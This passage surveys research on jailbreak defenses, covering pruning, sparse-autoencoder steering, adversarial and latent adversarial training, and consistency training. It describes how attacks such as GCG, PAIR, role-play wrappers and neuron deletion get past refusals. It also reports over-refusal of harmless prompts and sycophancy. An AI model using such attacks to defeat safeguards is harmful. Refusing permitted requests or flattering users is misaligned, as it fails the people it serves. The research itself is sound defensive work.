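They also found that the pruned model was worse than the original at predicting the text of jailbreak prompts, even when both models predicted the bare tasks equally well. They interpret this as a sign that the pruned model is better at detecting unnatural text. However, WANDA keeps the weights that matter most on the calibration data, so one would expect it to do more damage on text unlike that data. The worse predictions could therefore be a side effect of removing weights.

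### Testing the jailbreak evidence

Hasan and colleagues also tried GCG, an automated attack that uses gradients to search for a string of tokens that can be added to a harmful request to make the model comply. They ran it on ten requests at each level of sparsity. Separately, they placed requests from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, in their ten templates and counted how often LLaMA-2 Chat refused.

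| Sparsity of attention layers | GCG successes out of 10 | AdvBench refusals out of 5,720 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 5,699 |
| 10% | 5 | 5,704 |
| 20% | 4 | 5,706 |
| 30% | 0 | 5,695 |
| 40% | 4 | not tested |

Hasan and colleagues reported that the drop from 4 successes to 0 was statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.03. A two-sided Fisher exact test, which suits counts this small, gives about 0.09, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. They also tested four levels of sparsity, which made it more likely that one would look good by chance. The apparent improvement came at 30% sparsity, where the model had become easier to jailbreak with the handwritten templates. They suggest that a stronger attack calls for heavier pruning, but ten requests are too few to establish that.

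The AdvBench result is also weak. The number of prompts that the model failed to refuse fell from 21 to 14 at 20% sparsity and rose to 25 at 30%. Differences this small could well be due to chance, and the original model refused so many of the prompts that it had little room to improve. The best evidence is still the 8.5% rise on the 2,250 prompts, which comes from ten templates and one model released in 2023.

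### Pruning can also remove the protection

A model's refusals seem to depend on a small part of the network. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, cite several studies in which deleting 1% to 5% of a model's neurons greatly weakened its safety training but had little effect on its other abilities. They ran such an attack on four open-weight models and scored the replies to harmful requests from 0 (a refusal, or nothing useful) to 1 (a specific and convincing answer). Counting only the most harmful of five replies to each request, each model's average score was between 0.71 and 0.81.

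Deleting neurons requires access to the model's weights, so this is a different threat from a malicious prompt. But a developer who prunes a model to save memory could do similar damage by accident. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is likely, because standard methods keep the weights that matter most for predicting text in general. Refusing harmful requests is a tiny part of that task, so the weights behind it look redundant and are likely to be removed.

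Huang and colleagues offer this explanation but didn't measure it, since their experiments compare levels of numerical precision. The LLaMA-2 Chat results only partly fit it. Refusals fell at 30% sparsity but rose at 20%, so moderate pruning with a general-purpose score doesn't always damage refusal first.

### Removing the weights behind unsafe replies

A developer can also choose calibration data with safety in mind. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds on the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network contains a much smaller one that could do the same job if trained by itself. The paper suggests that language models also contain "unsafe tickets," small subnetworks responsible for harmful replies.

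They collect safe and unsafe replies from the model itself and use a modified WANDA score to find weights that contribute more to the unsafe replies than to the safe ones. They then prune one component at a time, recalculating the scores after each step, until they have removed about 3% of the model's weights. The table shows the effect on Mistral-7B. The harmless prompts resembled harmful requests, and another language model graded usefulness.

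| Version of Mistral-7B | Unsafe replies to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless prompts | Usefulness out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.8% | 22.7% | 8.07 |
| 3% removed evenly, in one pass | 11.2% | 36.3% | 2.70 |
| 3% removed step by step | 1.17% | 46.0% | 7.13 |
| Not pruned, but with a long safety prompt | 0% | 59.7% | 7.33 |

Step-by-step pruning also reduced the success rates of four automated jailbreak attacks, from between 46% and 54% to between 0.7% and 22%. Pruning evenly in one pass removed the same share of weights but ruined the model, so it matters a great deal which weights are removed. Compression doesn't always change safety much. When Si and colleagues stored the original model's weights with only 8 bits each, its share of unsafe replies fell only slightly, from 22.8% to 20.7%.

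The main drawback was that Mistral-7B refused twice as many harmless prompts. Two larger Mistral models did better. Their rates of unsafe replies fell from 24.2% to 4.3% and from 15.8% to 3.8%, while their refusal rates for harmless prompts each rose by about eight percentage points. A version of Llama 3 refused fewer harmless prompts after pruning, but one of the attacks still succeeded 43% of the time.

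Si and colleagues' analysis suggests that pruning mostly makes the model more likely to refuse. After pruning, the model predicted the text of harmful requests about as well as before, but it was less likely to produce the first word of an unsafe reply and more likely to produce a refusal. Its refusal rate on harmful requests rose from 55.7% to 93.2%. A shift towards refusing would also explain why Mistral-7B refused so many harmless prompts.

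The measurements also have a weakness, because the same automated classifier, Llama Guard, was used to label the replies that guided the pruning and to score the results. In its developer's tests, it caught 69% of unsafe content, so the pruned models may still give unsafe replies of the kinds it misses. Si and colleagues compared its labels with those of a stronger model, and they matched 84% of the time.

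### Spreading refusal over more neurons

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko use pruning for the opposite purpose, to make refusal depend on more of the network. They identify the neurons that matter most for refusal and switch off the most important of these. They then train the rest of the model to prefer safe replies to harmful ones, gradually switching off more of the identified neurons until the model has to refuse without any of them. Finally, they switch all the neurons back on, so the finished model is the same size as the original but has additional ways to recognize and refuse harmful requests.

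The table compares the models before and after this treatment. The first column of results gives the harmfulness score, from 0 to 1, after an attacker deletes neurons. The second gives the average success rate of ten ways to reword a harmful request, such as role play or a false claim of authority.

| Model | Harmfulness after neuron deletion | Success of reworded requests | Refusals of harmless prompts |
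|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 41.6% → 13.2% | 2% → 4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 48.3% → 17.8% | 5% → 1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 53.1% → 33.0% | 4% → 4% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 68.8% → 27.2% | 3% → 1% |

Attackers who knew that refusal was more spread out could delete more neurons, but tripling the number raised the scores only to between 0.25 and 0.39. The models' general abilities changed little, with MMLU scores moving by −3.2 to +0.7 percentage points.

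About two fifths of the improvement against the deletion attack came from more safety training rather than from pruning. When Dashtbani and Dmitrienko gave Gemma the same training without switching any neurons off, its score under the attack fell from 0.71 to 0.52. Training with random neurons switched off gave 0.50, and training with the refusal neurons switched off gave 0.23. They ran these comparisons only against neuron deletion, so it is unclear how much of the improvement against reworded requests comes from spreading refusal out.

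The refusal rates on harmless prompts may also be lower than they would be on less familiar prompts. The 100 test prompts came from the same collection as 150 of the training examples, so the models had trained on very similar questions. Still, the results are evidence against a simple version of the attack surface argument, because these models became safer when refusing involved more of the network, while their number of weights stayed the same.

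### Defenses based on sparse features

Because of superposition, a neuron usually helps represent several features, so deleting or adjusting it affects them all. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a much longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero. Each position represents a feature, ideally with a single meaning. Their lists have about 65,000 or 131,000 positions, depending on the model.

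One defense against jailbreaks finds which features to adjust by running each harmful request through the model twice, once alone and once inside a jailbreak template. The request's words are the same both times, so differences in the features on those words show what the template changed. The defense keeps the features that shift consistently across many requests and calculates their average shift. When the model is in use, the defense pushes those features back by a multiple of that average. It usually needs tens to hundreds of features to be effective.

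They learned the shifts from five templates and tested the defense against twelve attacks, seven of which were new to it. For comparison, they applied a similar correction directly to the layer's ordinary activations. The safety score in the table is 100 if every reply is harmless and 0 if every reply is as harmful as possible. They made each defense as strong as they could without lowering knowledge, instruction following or fluency by more than ten points.

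| Model | Safety without defense | Safety with sparse features | Safety with ordinary activations | Instruction following with sparse features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 | 63.3 | 60.4 | 65.7 → 56.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 | 70.5 | 70.1 | 81.1 → 71.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 | 74.1 | 67.4 | 84.5 → 77.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.3 | 70.4 | 57.3 | 80.2 → 72.8 |

Sparse features gave the better result on all four models, though the difference on Gemma-2-9B was negligible. The main drawback was that the models followed instructions less well. This may be partly because the defense affects harmless prompts as well as jailbreaks. Assogba and colleagues show that it is mathematically the same as adding one fixed list of numbers to the layer's activations at every token. At full strength, the defense raised safety to about 99 on every model, but the replies were barely readable.

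They also tested it against PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the prompt based on the target's replies. Safety scores were 17 to 22 without a defense, 25 to 36 with the defense under the ten-point limit on losses, and 34 to 68 under a 25-point limit.

Sparsity alone doesn't explain why the method works. When Assogba and colleagues compared 13 autoencoders for the Gemma models, the sparser ones weren't consistently better at defending the models. Success seemed to depend on whether the autoencoder happened to have features relevant to jailbreaks.

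The finding by Assogba and colleagues that most complicates the case for pruning is that jailbreaks can suppress features inside the model. In Llama, the jailbreak template weakened all 25 of the highest-ranked features, and 19 of them were never active on the request once the template surrounded it. If jailbreaks mainly work by suppressing features that a plain harmful request would activate, deleting those features would make the model more vulnerable, and a defense would have to restore them instead. Some other component may do the suppressing, and a developer might be able to remove it, but they didn't look for one.

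They also compared their method with latent adversarial training, which trains a model to behave safely while an adversary disturbs its internal activations. On Qwen, latent adversarial training did better than sparse features, with a safety score of 79.5 and a smaller drop in instruction following, from 80.2 to 76.5. On Llama, it raised safety to 99.8, but instruction following fell from 84.5 to 17.4.

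## Training against an adversary

Adversarial training means training a model on the worst inputs that a search can find within a set limit. Latent adversarial training is one of several methods that attack a model during training and teach it to respond correctly anyway. The argument for adversarial training is that developers should reduce sensitivity only where they can show that an attacker could exploit it. A Lipschitz bound limits useful and exploitable responses alike, and a pruning score only estimates which weights are unneeded. A successful attack is more direct evidence, because it is a specific change that changes the answer when it shouldn't. The method depends on the search, since training can correct only the weaknesses that the search finds and others like them.

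### The min-max objective

A loss function measures how wrong a model's answer is, and ordinary training looks for the weights θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training first replaces each input x with the worst version that an attacker could make of it:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here y is the right answer, δ is the attacker's change and ε is the largest change allowed. The attacker solves the inner problem (the max) and the developer solves the outer one (the min).

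Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry et al., 2018) approximates the solution with projected gradient descent, which takes a series of small steps and pulls the result back whenever it exceeds the limit.

In a simple example, an attacker changes a two-pixel image in steps of length 0.8, and the total change can be at most 1 in straight-line distance. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and finds that the loss rises fastest in the direction (0.6, 0.8). A step in that direction gives a change of (0.48, 0.64), which is within the limit. The network's response is curved, so the gradient is different at the new point, and the loss now rises fastest in the direction (0.8, −0.6). A second step brings the total change to (1.12, 0.16), which has a length of 1.13 and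 is over the limit, so the attacker scales it back to a length of 1, or (0.99, 0.14).

After a fixed number of attack steps, the developer computes the loss on the altered image, still with its original label, and adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. In the next round, the attacker has to search for a new change, because it aimed the old one at the old weights. Each attack step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so using ten attack steps per round makes training take about eleven times as much computation.

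In the worked example, training against an attacker shrinks the unneeded weights. The hundred idle inputs were always 0, so ordinary training never changed their weights. When an attacker lowers each of those inputs to −0.1, training can change the weights. Because the right answer is yes, training lowers all hundred weights from 0.1 towards 0. If a weight fell below 0, the attacker would raise that input instead, and training would push the weight back up.

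Adversarial training also reduces the weights on the extra inputs in the second version of the example, where they help predict the answer, because an attacker who can move each input by 0.15 can reverse them. The developer doesn't have to know whether a sensitivity is left over or useful, but removing a useful one makes the model less accurate. This is likely one reason Crawford and colleagues' adversarially trained classifier scored six percentage points lower on normal images.

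### What it achieved on images

Madry's team trained a classifier for handwritten digits this way and then attacked it with projected gradient descent. According to *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, its accuracy didn't fall sharply until the attacker could move an image by about 4 units in straight-line distance. By then the attack was erasing parts of digits instead of adding what looked like noise. It removed part of the loop of a 9 to make a 7 or a 4, or the left side of an 8 to make a 3. The classifier was still vulnerable, particularly to attacks that used no gradients or used second derivatives.

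Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo found something similar with photographs in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They trained classifiers to withstand changes of 1, 3 or 10 units, then attacked them with changes of up to 30 units. For comparison, two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130 units. When people saw the altered images for up to 0.8 seconds, their judgments of what was in them changed too. Random changes of 30 units had no effect on people.

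People no longer recognize the original in many of these images, so the images aren't adversarial examples. Adversarial training had removed so many of the classifiers' sensitivities that people don't share that attackers had to use ones that people do share. This is encouraging for anyone who wants models to perceive images as people do, but it also implies that a model could match human perception closely and still be open to attack, because small, well-chosen changes can mislead people too, at least at a glance.

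### From pixels to embeddings

Projected gradient descent needs inputs that can change gradually, but text is made of discrete tokens. Searching through whole tokens is slow, since a string of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 has about 10¹⁰² possible values. The first adversarial training method for language models, from 2024, still used real jailbreak prompts, which took a lot of computation to find.

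Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, study a cheaper approach. In continuous adversarial training, the attacker changes the tokens' embeddings instead of the tokens. Each harmful request x comes with a harmful reply to avoid and a safe reply to give instead. The attacker looks for the change δ*, of at most ε per token, that makes the harmful reply most likely. The developer then minimizes

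−α · log [ p(safe reply | E(x) + δ*) / p(harmful reply | E(x) + δ*) ] − log p(good answer | ordinary request),

where E(x) is the list of embeddings for the request and α sets how much safety counts. The first term makes the safe reply more likely than the harmful one under attack. The second keeps the model useful on ordinary requests, which the attacker leaves alone.

Fu and Wang applied this to six models with ε set to 0.05. Training took about 6 minutes for the smallest model and 13 to 17 minutes for the others. In the table below, GCG is the attack that uses an optimized string of tokens, and PAIR is the one that repeatedly rewrites the prompt. The last column shows how often a judge preferred the model's answers to ordinary requests over answers from Davinci003, an older OpenAI model.

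| Model | Success rate of GCG | Success rate of PAIR | Win rate on ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6% → 12.6% | 64.4% → 7.8% | 76.9% → 36.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6% → 7.4% | 56.0% → 12.2% | 91.0% → 15.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0% → 23.6% | 24.2% → 13.4% | 86.7% → 67.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2% → 3.4% | 41.8% → 5.0% | 86.0% → 45.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% → 20.6% | 46.2% → 15.2% | 91.1% → 77.1% |
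| Gemma-2B | 41.8% → 18.0% | 21.0% → 4.4% | 64.0% → 41.8% |

Jailbreaks became much less successful, but every model also became less useful, and Mistral lost most of its usefulness. It's unclear from the win rate whether Mistral was refusing harmless requests or answering them badly.

### Why the radius matters

The perturbed embeddings usually don't correspond to any token, so it isn't obvious why training on them should help against prompts that users can type. Fu and Wang proved a result about this for a much simpler model, a linear transformer. The prompt contains N solved examples of a linear regression problem, and the model has to predict the answer to one more.

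During training, the adversary changes the embeddings of the examples by up to ε each. Afterwards, an attacker changes the last M examples themselves by up to ρ each, much as a jailbreak might add text to the end of a prompt. The min-max problem is too hard to solve directly, so Fu and Wang replaced its loss with a simpler upper bound, worked out the model that minimizes this bound, and then limited that model's error under attack. Up to constant factors, the expected error is at most

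(1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) + a constant.

The σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, and σ_min is the smallest. The training radius ε appears only in the denominator, so a larger radius lowers the limit on the error. Training against changes to embeddings therefore gives some protection against changes to the examples themselves.

The simplest case shows how this protection arises. Suppose the data are single numbers with a variance of 1, the prompt contains a great many examples, and the embedding multiplies each number by w. Fu and Wang's solution then predicts the correct answer multiplied by w²/(w² + ε²). The prediction is correct when ε is 0 and half the correct value when ε equals w. A larger radius ε makes the model rely less on the examples in its prompt, which reduces the influence of an attacker who changes them, but also the influence of untampered examples.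 As ε grows, the prediction approaches 0 whatever the examples are, which is excessive invariance.

The theorem is only weak evidence about real language models. It gives only an upper bound on the error, and the error need not fall when the bound does. It also takes the trained embedding matrix as given, although a model could blunt the perturbations by learning larger embeddings. The effect of the radius depends on its size relative to the singular values. If they were all 1, a radius of 0.05 would lower the first term by less than a thousandth of one percent. Fu and Wang used that radius in all their main experiments on language models, so they didn't test whether a larger one would help.

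They did test another implication, that embedding matrices should have neither very large nor very small singular values. With a penalty on the spread of the singular values, Vicuna's win rate after training rose from 36.7% to 65.1%, but PAIR's success rate also rose, from 7.8% to 16.0%. On Llama-3.1, the win rate fell from 45.7% to 29.7%. They conclude that the penalty improves the balance between safety and usefulness, but they also reduced α, the weight given to safety, from 0.5 to 0.1 in the penalized runs. That change alone could explain Vicuna's better answers and weaker defense. Varying the penalty's strength from 0.2 to 1.0 had no clear effect, which also suggests that the penalty may not be responsible.

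### Attacking the model's internal activations

Latent adversarial training moves the attack deeper into the network. An attacker who rewrites a whole paragraph makes a large change to the text, but what matters is the effect on the model's activations. A search that changes the activations directly can skip the problem of finding the right words. If h stands for the activations at some layer, the attacker looks for

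δ* = the change with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε that makes a chosen harmful reply most likely, given h + δ.

The developer leaves δ* in place and trains the model to refuse, while a second loss term preserves its answers to harmless requests. When Assogba and colleagues compared this method with their sparse features, they limited the change to a straight-line distance of 6 and ran 16 steps of projected gradient descent for each attack.

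Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration*, avoid the search for an attack. They run 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests through the model and average the differences in activations between the two groups. They keep only the dimensions in which the difference varies least from pair to pair, because those are the most consistent signs of a harmful request. Subtracting this pattern from the activations makes a harmful request look harmless to the model, which is how they think many jailbreaks work. They then train the model to refuse harmful requests even when the pattern has been subtracted.

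Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* that both kinds of attack are too narrow. An attacker that always aims for a fixed harmful reply, or always removes the same signal, trains the model against only one kind of failure. Real jailbreaks produce many kinds, including role play, computer code and replies in other languages. Their method, released in October 2026, looks for many different changes to the activations that each strongly affect what the model does later, without specifying a harmful reply.

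The search starts with 64 random directions, each of length 1. It adds each direction separately, multiplied by a fixed strength, to the activations of every token at layer 10, and records how the activations at layer 20 shift. It averages that shift over eight harmful requests, so a direction scores well only if it pushes the model the same way on different requests. The 64 average shifts form the columns of a matrix. Over ten steps, the search adjusts the directions to increase the matrix's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values.

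The nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values, rewards shifts that are both large and different from one another. Suppose two directions each cause a shift of length 3. If the shifts point the same way, the singular values are 4.24 and 0, so the norm is 4.24. If they are at right angles, the singular values are both 3, so the norm is 6. Without this reward for variety, the search could end up with 64 copies of the same attack.

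The search produces harmful replies even though its objective doesn't measure harm, because a large shift from the model's normal behavior on a harmful request is often a shift away from refusing. In one run, 17% of replies were clearly harmful with random directions, and 72% were after two search steps. The developer then trains the model to refuse harmful requests under all 64 changes. On harmless requests, training keeps the model's next-token probabilities close to those of the original model, even with the changes in place. Because one search yields 64 attacks, each takes about 0.012 seconds to construct, compared with 0.85 seconds for the version with a fixed harmful reply.

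### Safety, over-refusal and capability

Chen and colleagues compared the two versions on three models. The harmfulness score in the table runs from 0 to 100 and is an average over seven jailbreak attacks. It measures how useful a reply would be to someone with bad intentions, not how often attacks succeed. The last column averages three tests of reasoning, math and truthfulness.

| Model | Training | Harmfulness under attack | Refusals of harmless borderline prompts | Average test score |
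|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 29.4 | 5.6% | 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed harmful reply | 10.2 | 21.5% | 75.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Target-free | 4.1 | 12.5% | 76.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 15.7 | 10.0% | 63.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | Fixed harmful reply | 6.6 | 38.4% | 61.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | Target-free | 4.2 | 19.5% | 63.1 |
| Mistral-7B | Original | 50.8 | 1.2% | 58.1 |
| Mistral-7B | Fixed harmful reply | 12.7 | 4.7% | 56.8 |
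| Mistral-7B | Target-free | 5.3 | 4.2% | 57.3 |

The target-free version was safer on all three models and worsened both other measures less. But it still roughly doubled wrongful refusals on Qwen and Llama and more than tripled them on Mistral. The true increase may be larger, because the developers trained on 1,000 borderline prompts from the same collection as the test prompts, although no prompt appeared in both sets.

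Yi and colleagues attribute over-refusal to how training changes the model's activations. Training separates the activations for harmful and harmless requests more sharply, and requests that merely sound dangerous can end up on the harmful side. Their correction is applied while the model is in use. A simple classifier reads the activations at each layer, and if it classifies a request as one that only sounds harmful, the system shifts the activations just far enough towards the harmless side to change that classification. The method depends heavily on the classifier, because if it misclassified a harmful request as one that only sounds harmful, the system would shift that request's activations towards the harmless side too.

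How much capability a model loses varies a lot between experiments. In Chen's tests, the version with a fixed harmful reply lowered Llama's average score by two points. In the comparison by Assogba and colleagues, a slightly newer Llama lost most of its ability to follow instructions. The two teams used different training data and measured different abilities, and a model can still answer test questions correctly when it no longer follows instructions well. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) also criticizes the method for damaging usefulness and for needing more than 150,000 training samples, but Chen's experiments used only about 3,000 prompts.

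Chen's experiments also don't fully fit the theory about the radius. On Qwen, stronger changes to the activations improved safety up to a strength of 15. Beyond that, the model became slightly less safe, refused more harmless prompts and gave worse answers. Chen and colleagues think that very strong changes push the activations into states that no real prompt would produce, so the model learns little of use from them. Fu and Wang's bound, which concerns embeddings in a linear model, has no such turning point.

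### Attacks that training did not include

A common objection is that adversarial training only patches the weaknesses the developer searched for. A reader of *Ironing Out the Squiggles* raised this objection in a comment, suggesting that the training reduces a model's reliance on certain features without fixing the underlying problem.

The results on language models partly answer this. Neither Fu and Wang's training nor Chen's included any jailbreak prompts. Fu and Wang changed each embedding by at most 0.05, yet their models also resisted attacks that rewrite the whole prompt. DeepInception, which wraps a request in layers of fiction, succeeded 15% to 59% of the time on the original models. After training, it succeeded 8% of the time on Llama-2, 5.8% on Vicuna and at most 1% on the other four.

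But protection varied by type of attack. Chen and colleagues included two attacks that differ a lot from the usual ones. One translates harmful requests into other languages, and the other, CodeChameleon, scrambles the request and gives the model code for unscrambling it.

| Model | Translation: original → fixed reply → target-free | CodeChameleon: original → fixed reply → target-free |
|---|---|---|
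| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.8 → 6.4 → 3.7 | 23.3 → 19.9 → 6.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 10.0 → 4.2 → 3.5 | 22.3 → 19.2 → 8.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 34.5 → 11.3 → 6.2 | 25.9 → 22.8 → 8.9 |

Training against a fixed harmful reply helped considerably with translated requests but hardly at all with scrambled ones. This supports the objection for narrow searches. The target-free search did much better, apparently because some of its directions had made the model reply in code, even though nobody had given the search a coding attack to imitate.

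A further experiment on Qwen suggests that the variety of attack directions matters more than their number. Chen and colleagues generated 512 directions and trained one copy of the model on all of them and a second copy on only the 64 that differed most from one another. The two were equally safe. A copy trained on a single direction aimed at a fixed reply was less safe, and a copy trained to refuse without any attack was less safe still. This last copy had the lowest training loss, so a developer who looked only at the loss would have picked the least safe model.

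The objection still applies to the target-free method. Chen and colleagues note that adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations covers only straight-line changes, while real jailbreaks probably alter activations in more complicated ways. The most harmful remaining attack on Qwen and Mistral was TAP, in which another language model revises the prompt after seeing the target's replies. It scored above 11 on both models. Neither team reports testing its defense against attacks designed specifically to get past it.

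### Model size and the balance between attack and defense

If a robust model has to be larger, as Bubeck and Sellke's law implies, adversarial training might work better as models grow. But attackers also benefit from more computing power. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) compared the two trends across models spanning about three orders of magnitude in size. Many of their tests involved classifying text, for example as spam or not spam.

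Larger models were somewhat more robust on most tasks without adversarial training, but not reliably. During adversarial training, they needed fewer adversarial examples to improve, although each example took more computation. Their robustness also carried over better to kinds of attack they hadn't trained on. Attackers succeeded more often against every model when they used more computation.

At the sizes studied, attackers had the advantage. When a developer doubled the computation used for adversarial training, an attacker could restore the old success rate with less than double the computation. If the attacker needed 1.5 times as much for each doubling, then after ten doublings the developer would be using about 1,000 times its original computation and the attacker only about 58 times. The attackers' advantage shrank as models grew, so Howe and colleagues think that defenders could eventually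 gain the advantage, though this extrapolates beyond the models they tested. The comparison also concerns growth rates, not total computation. The totals matter because a developer trains a model once, while an attacker may have to repeat the computation for each new attack.

A model's size alone isn't much protection against jailbreaks. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found that size didn't predict robustness among seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The models came from five developers with different training methods, which could easily have hidden a modest effect of size. The models' ranking also changed with the measure of success.

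### Can more capacity iron out the squiggles?

In 2018, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI alignment, disagreed about how far this approach could go. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* takes its title from their exchange. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to produce models with "weird squiggles," inputs that look typical but make the model depart from what its trainers intended. He wrote, "You cannot iron out the squiggles just by using more computing power." He also doubted that, by the time people were trying to build artificial general intelligence, anyone would have a competitive training method that left no squiggles for a powerful intelligence to find.

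Christiano had guessed that robustness requires a larger model. He expected adversarial training to work with enough capacity and data, and asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

The disagreement matters because people might use such models to rate actions for another system. A model could judge almost every ordinary action correctly, but if the other system searches a vast number of possible actions for the one with the highest rating, it may well find one of the rare cases that the model gets wrong.

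The results on images mostly favor Christiano's narrower prediction. Madry's digit classifier failed mainly when the digits themselves changed, and the attacks in Gaziv's experiment also worked on people. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* treats Gaziv's result as a clue that the problem can be solved, perhaps with more computation. Howe and colleagues found that larger models gain more from adversarial training, which also suggests this. But years after Madry's work, the adversarially trained classifier in Chiron's comparison still got 38% of images wrong on CIFAR-10, an easy dataset, under attacks at a distance of 0.5.

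*Adversarial Spheres*, by Gilmer and colleagues, illustrates Yudkowsky's worry. They trained a network to tell whether a point lay on a sphere of radius 1 or on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3, in a space with many dimensions. After a million training points, it made no errors on 10 million new ones. Yet the boundary it had learned was wrong in most directions, so it assigned some points on each sphere to the other. A person could solve the task perfectly by noticing that every point is at one of two distances from the center. The result shows that a model can pass millions of random tests and still have errors for an attacker to find. It doesn't show that adversarial training would fail, because the network had only ordinary training.

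Christiano's optimism was also more qualified than the exchange suggests. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (Zhu, 2018), a summary of Christiano's views that he had no major disagreements with, lists worst-case guarantees among the most important open problems in his research program. Robustness to adversarial inputs is part of that problem, and Zhu warns that it might be extraordinarily difficult.

His prediction concerned small changes to natural images, where a developer can assume that the right label stays the same. There is no such rule for arbitrary text or proposed actions. The reader of *Ironing Out the Squiggles* who criticized adversarial training also made this point, adding that developers would then need people to judge the altered inputs, which is slow and expensive, and that those people can also be fooled. In the jailbreak experiments, developers avoid this difficulty by starting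 from requests they already know are harmful, so the right response is always to refuse.

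## Training a model to ignore irrelevant cues

Adversarial training searches for input changes that cause a model to respond wrongly. For language models, a developer can often name some of these changes in advance. For example, a user's guess shouldn't change the answer to a factual question, and a request the model should refuse doesn't become acceptable when the user asks for the answer as a play. In consistency training, the developer chooses a cue that shouldn't affect the response, collects pairs of prompts that differ only in that cue, and trains the model to respond to both in the same way.

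Consistency training suits text better than a limit on the size of a change, because adding three paragraphs of role play to a prompt may leave the underlying request the same. It also doesn't require anyone to work out the right response to the altered prompt, because the model's own response to the plain prompt serves as the label.

### One request, two wrappings

Irpan and colleagues call the plain version of a prompt the clean prompt and the altered version the wrapped prompt. In sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, the wrapping is a remark added to the question about which answer the user prefers. In a jailbreak, it is a story, a role or a claim of special permission added to a harmful request. In both cases the model usually behaves well on the clean prompt, so it already has the ability that the wrapping disrupts.

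Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write the requirement that a model ignore irrelevant cues as f(g(x)) = f(x), where f is the model and g adds the cues to a prompt x. They point out that a single answer rarely reveals a violation. If an assistant praises a user's essay, the essay may be good. The sycophancy shows up only when the assistant criticizes the same essay after the user says a rival wrote it.

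The scheme suits jailbreaks less well. A jailbreak can wrap a harmful request in a request for a play, but a developer doesn't want the model to ignore requests for plays, since they are legitimate. The wrapping shouldn't affect whether the model refuses, but it should affect almost everything else about the reply.

The usual alternative is to fine-tune the model on good responses written by people or other models. Irpan and colleagues describe two ways these responses can go stale. If the developer changes the rules for how the model should respond, the old responses still teach the old rules. If the responses came from a weaker model, training on them can make the new model worse. Training on fresh responses from the model itself avoids both problems.

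### Matching the output

Chua and colleagues introduced the output method to reduce biased reasoning, and Irpan and colleagues extended it to jailbreaks. The current model first answers every clean prompt, and the developer saves the answers. The developer then trains the model, in one pass through the data, to give each saved answer to the corresponding wrapped prompt. For a saved answer made up of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is the ordinary one for fine-tuning:

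loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | wrapped prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

In the earlier 2 + 2 example, where option A is 5 and option B is 4, the wrapped prompt adds that the user likes answer A. Suppose the model answers B to the clean prompt, but the remark lowers its probability of answering B to 0.4. The loss on that token is −log 0.4, or about 0.92. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.11. The loss would be calculated the same way if the model's answer to the clean prompt were wrong.

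### Matching the activations

The activation method, which Irpan and colleagues introduced, compares what happens inside the network. Let h(p)[t, l] be the list of activations that layer l passes on at token t of prompt p. The loss is

average over t and l of ‖h(wrapped)[t, l] − h₀(clean)[t, l]‖²

h₀ comes from the original model and stays fixed, so training can only move the wrapped activations towards the clean ones. If the activations at one token and layer are (0.2, 1.0) for the clean prompt and (0.5, 0.6) for the wrapped one, that pair contributes 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25 to the loss. The loss penalizes the response to one specified change of input, unlike a Lipschitz bound, which limits the response to every possible change.

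The average covers every layer but only the shared ending, the longest run of tokens that ends both prompts. In the 2 + 2 example, the remark comes first, so the shared ending is the whole question. The question's tokens are identical in both prompts, but their activations differ because attention carries information forward from the remark. Training reduces that influence. When the team tried to match activations at every position, the model's behavior diverged. A drawback of using only the shared ending is that it becomes very short, perhaps only the marker that closes the prompt, when a jailbreak adds text after the request.

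Before training, Irpan and colleagues checked whether matching activations would help. They ran Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on clean questions and recorded its activations. They then ran the wrapped questions and overwrote the activations with the recorded ones, a technique called patching. When they patched every layer at every token of the prompt, but not the response, the model avoided sycophancy 86% of the time, compared with 49% without patching. Patching a single middle layer gave 65%, so the remark evidently influences the answer through several paths in the model.

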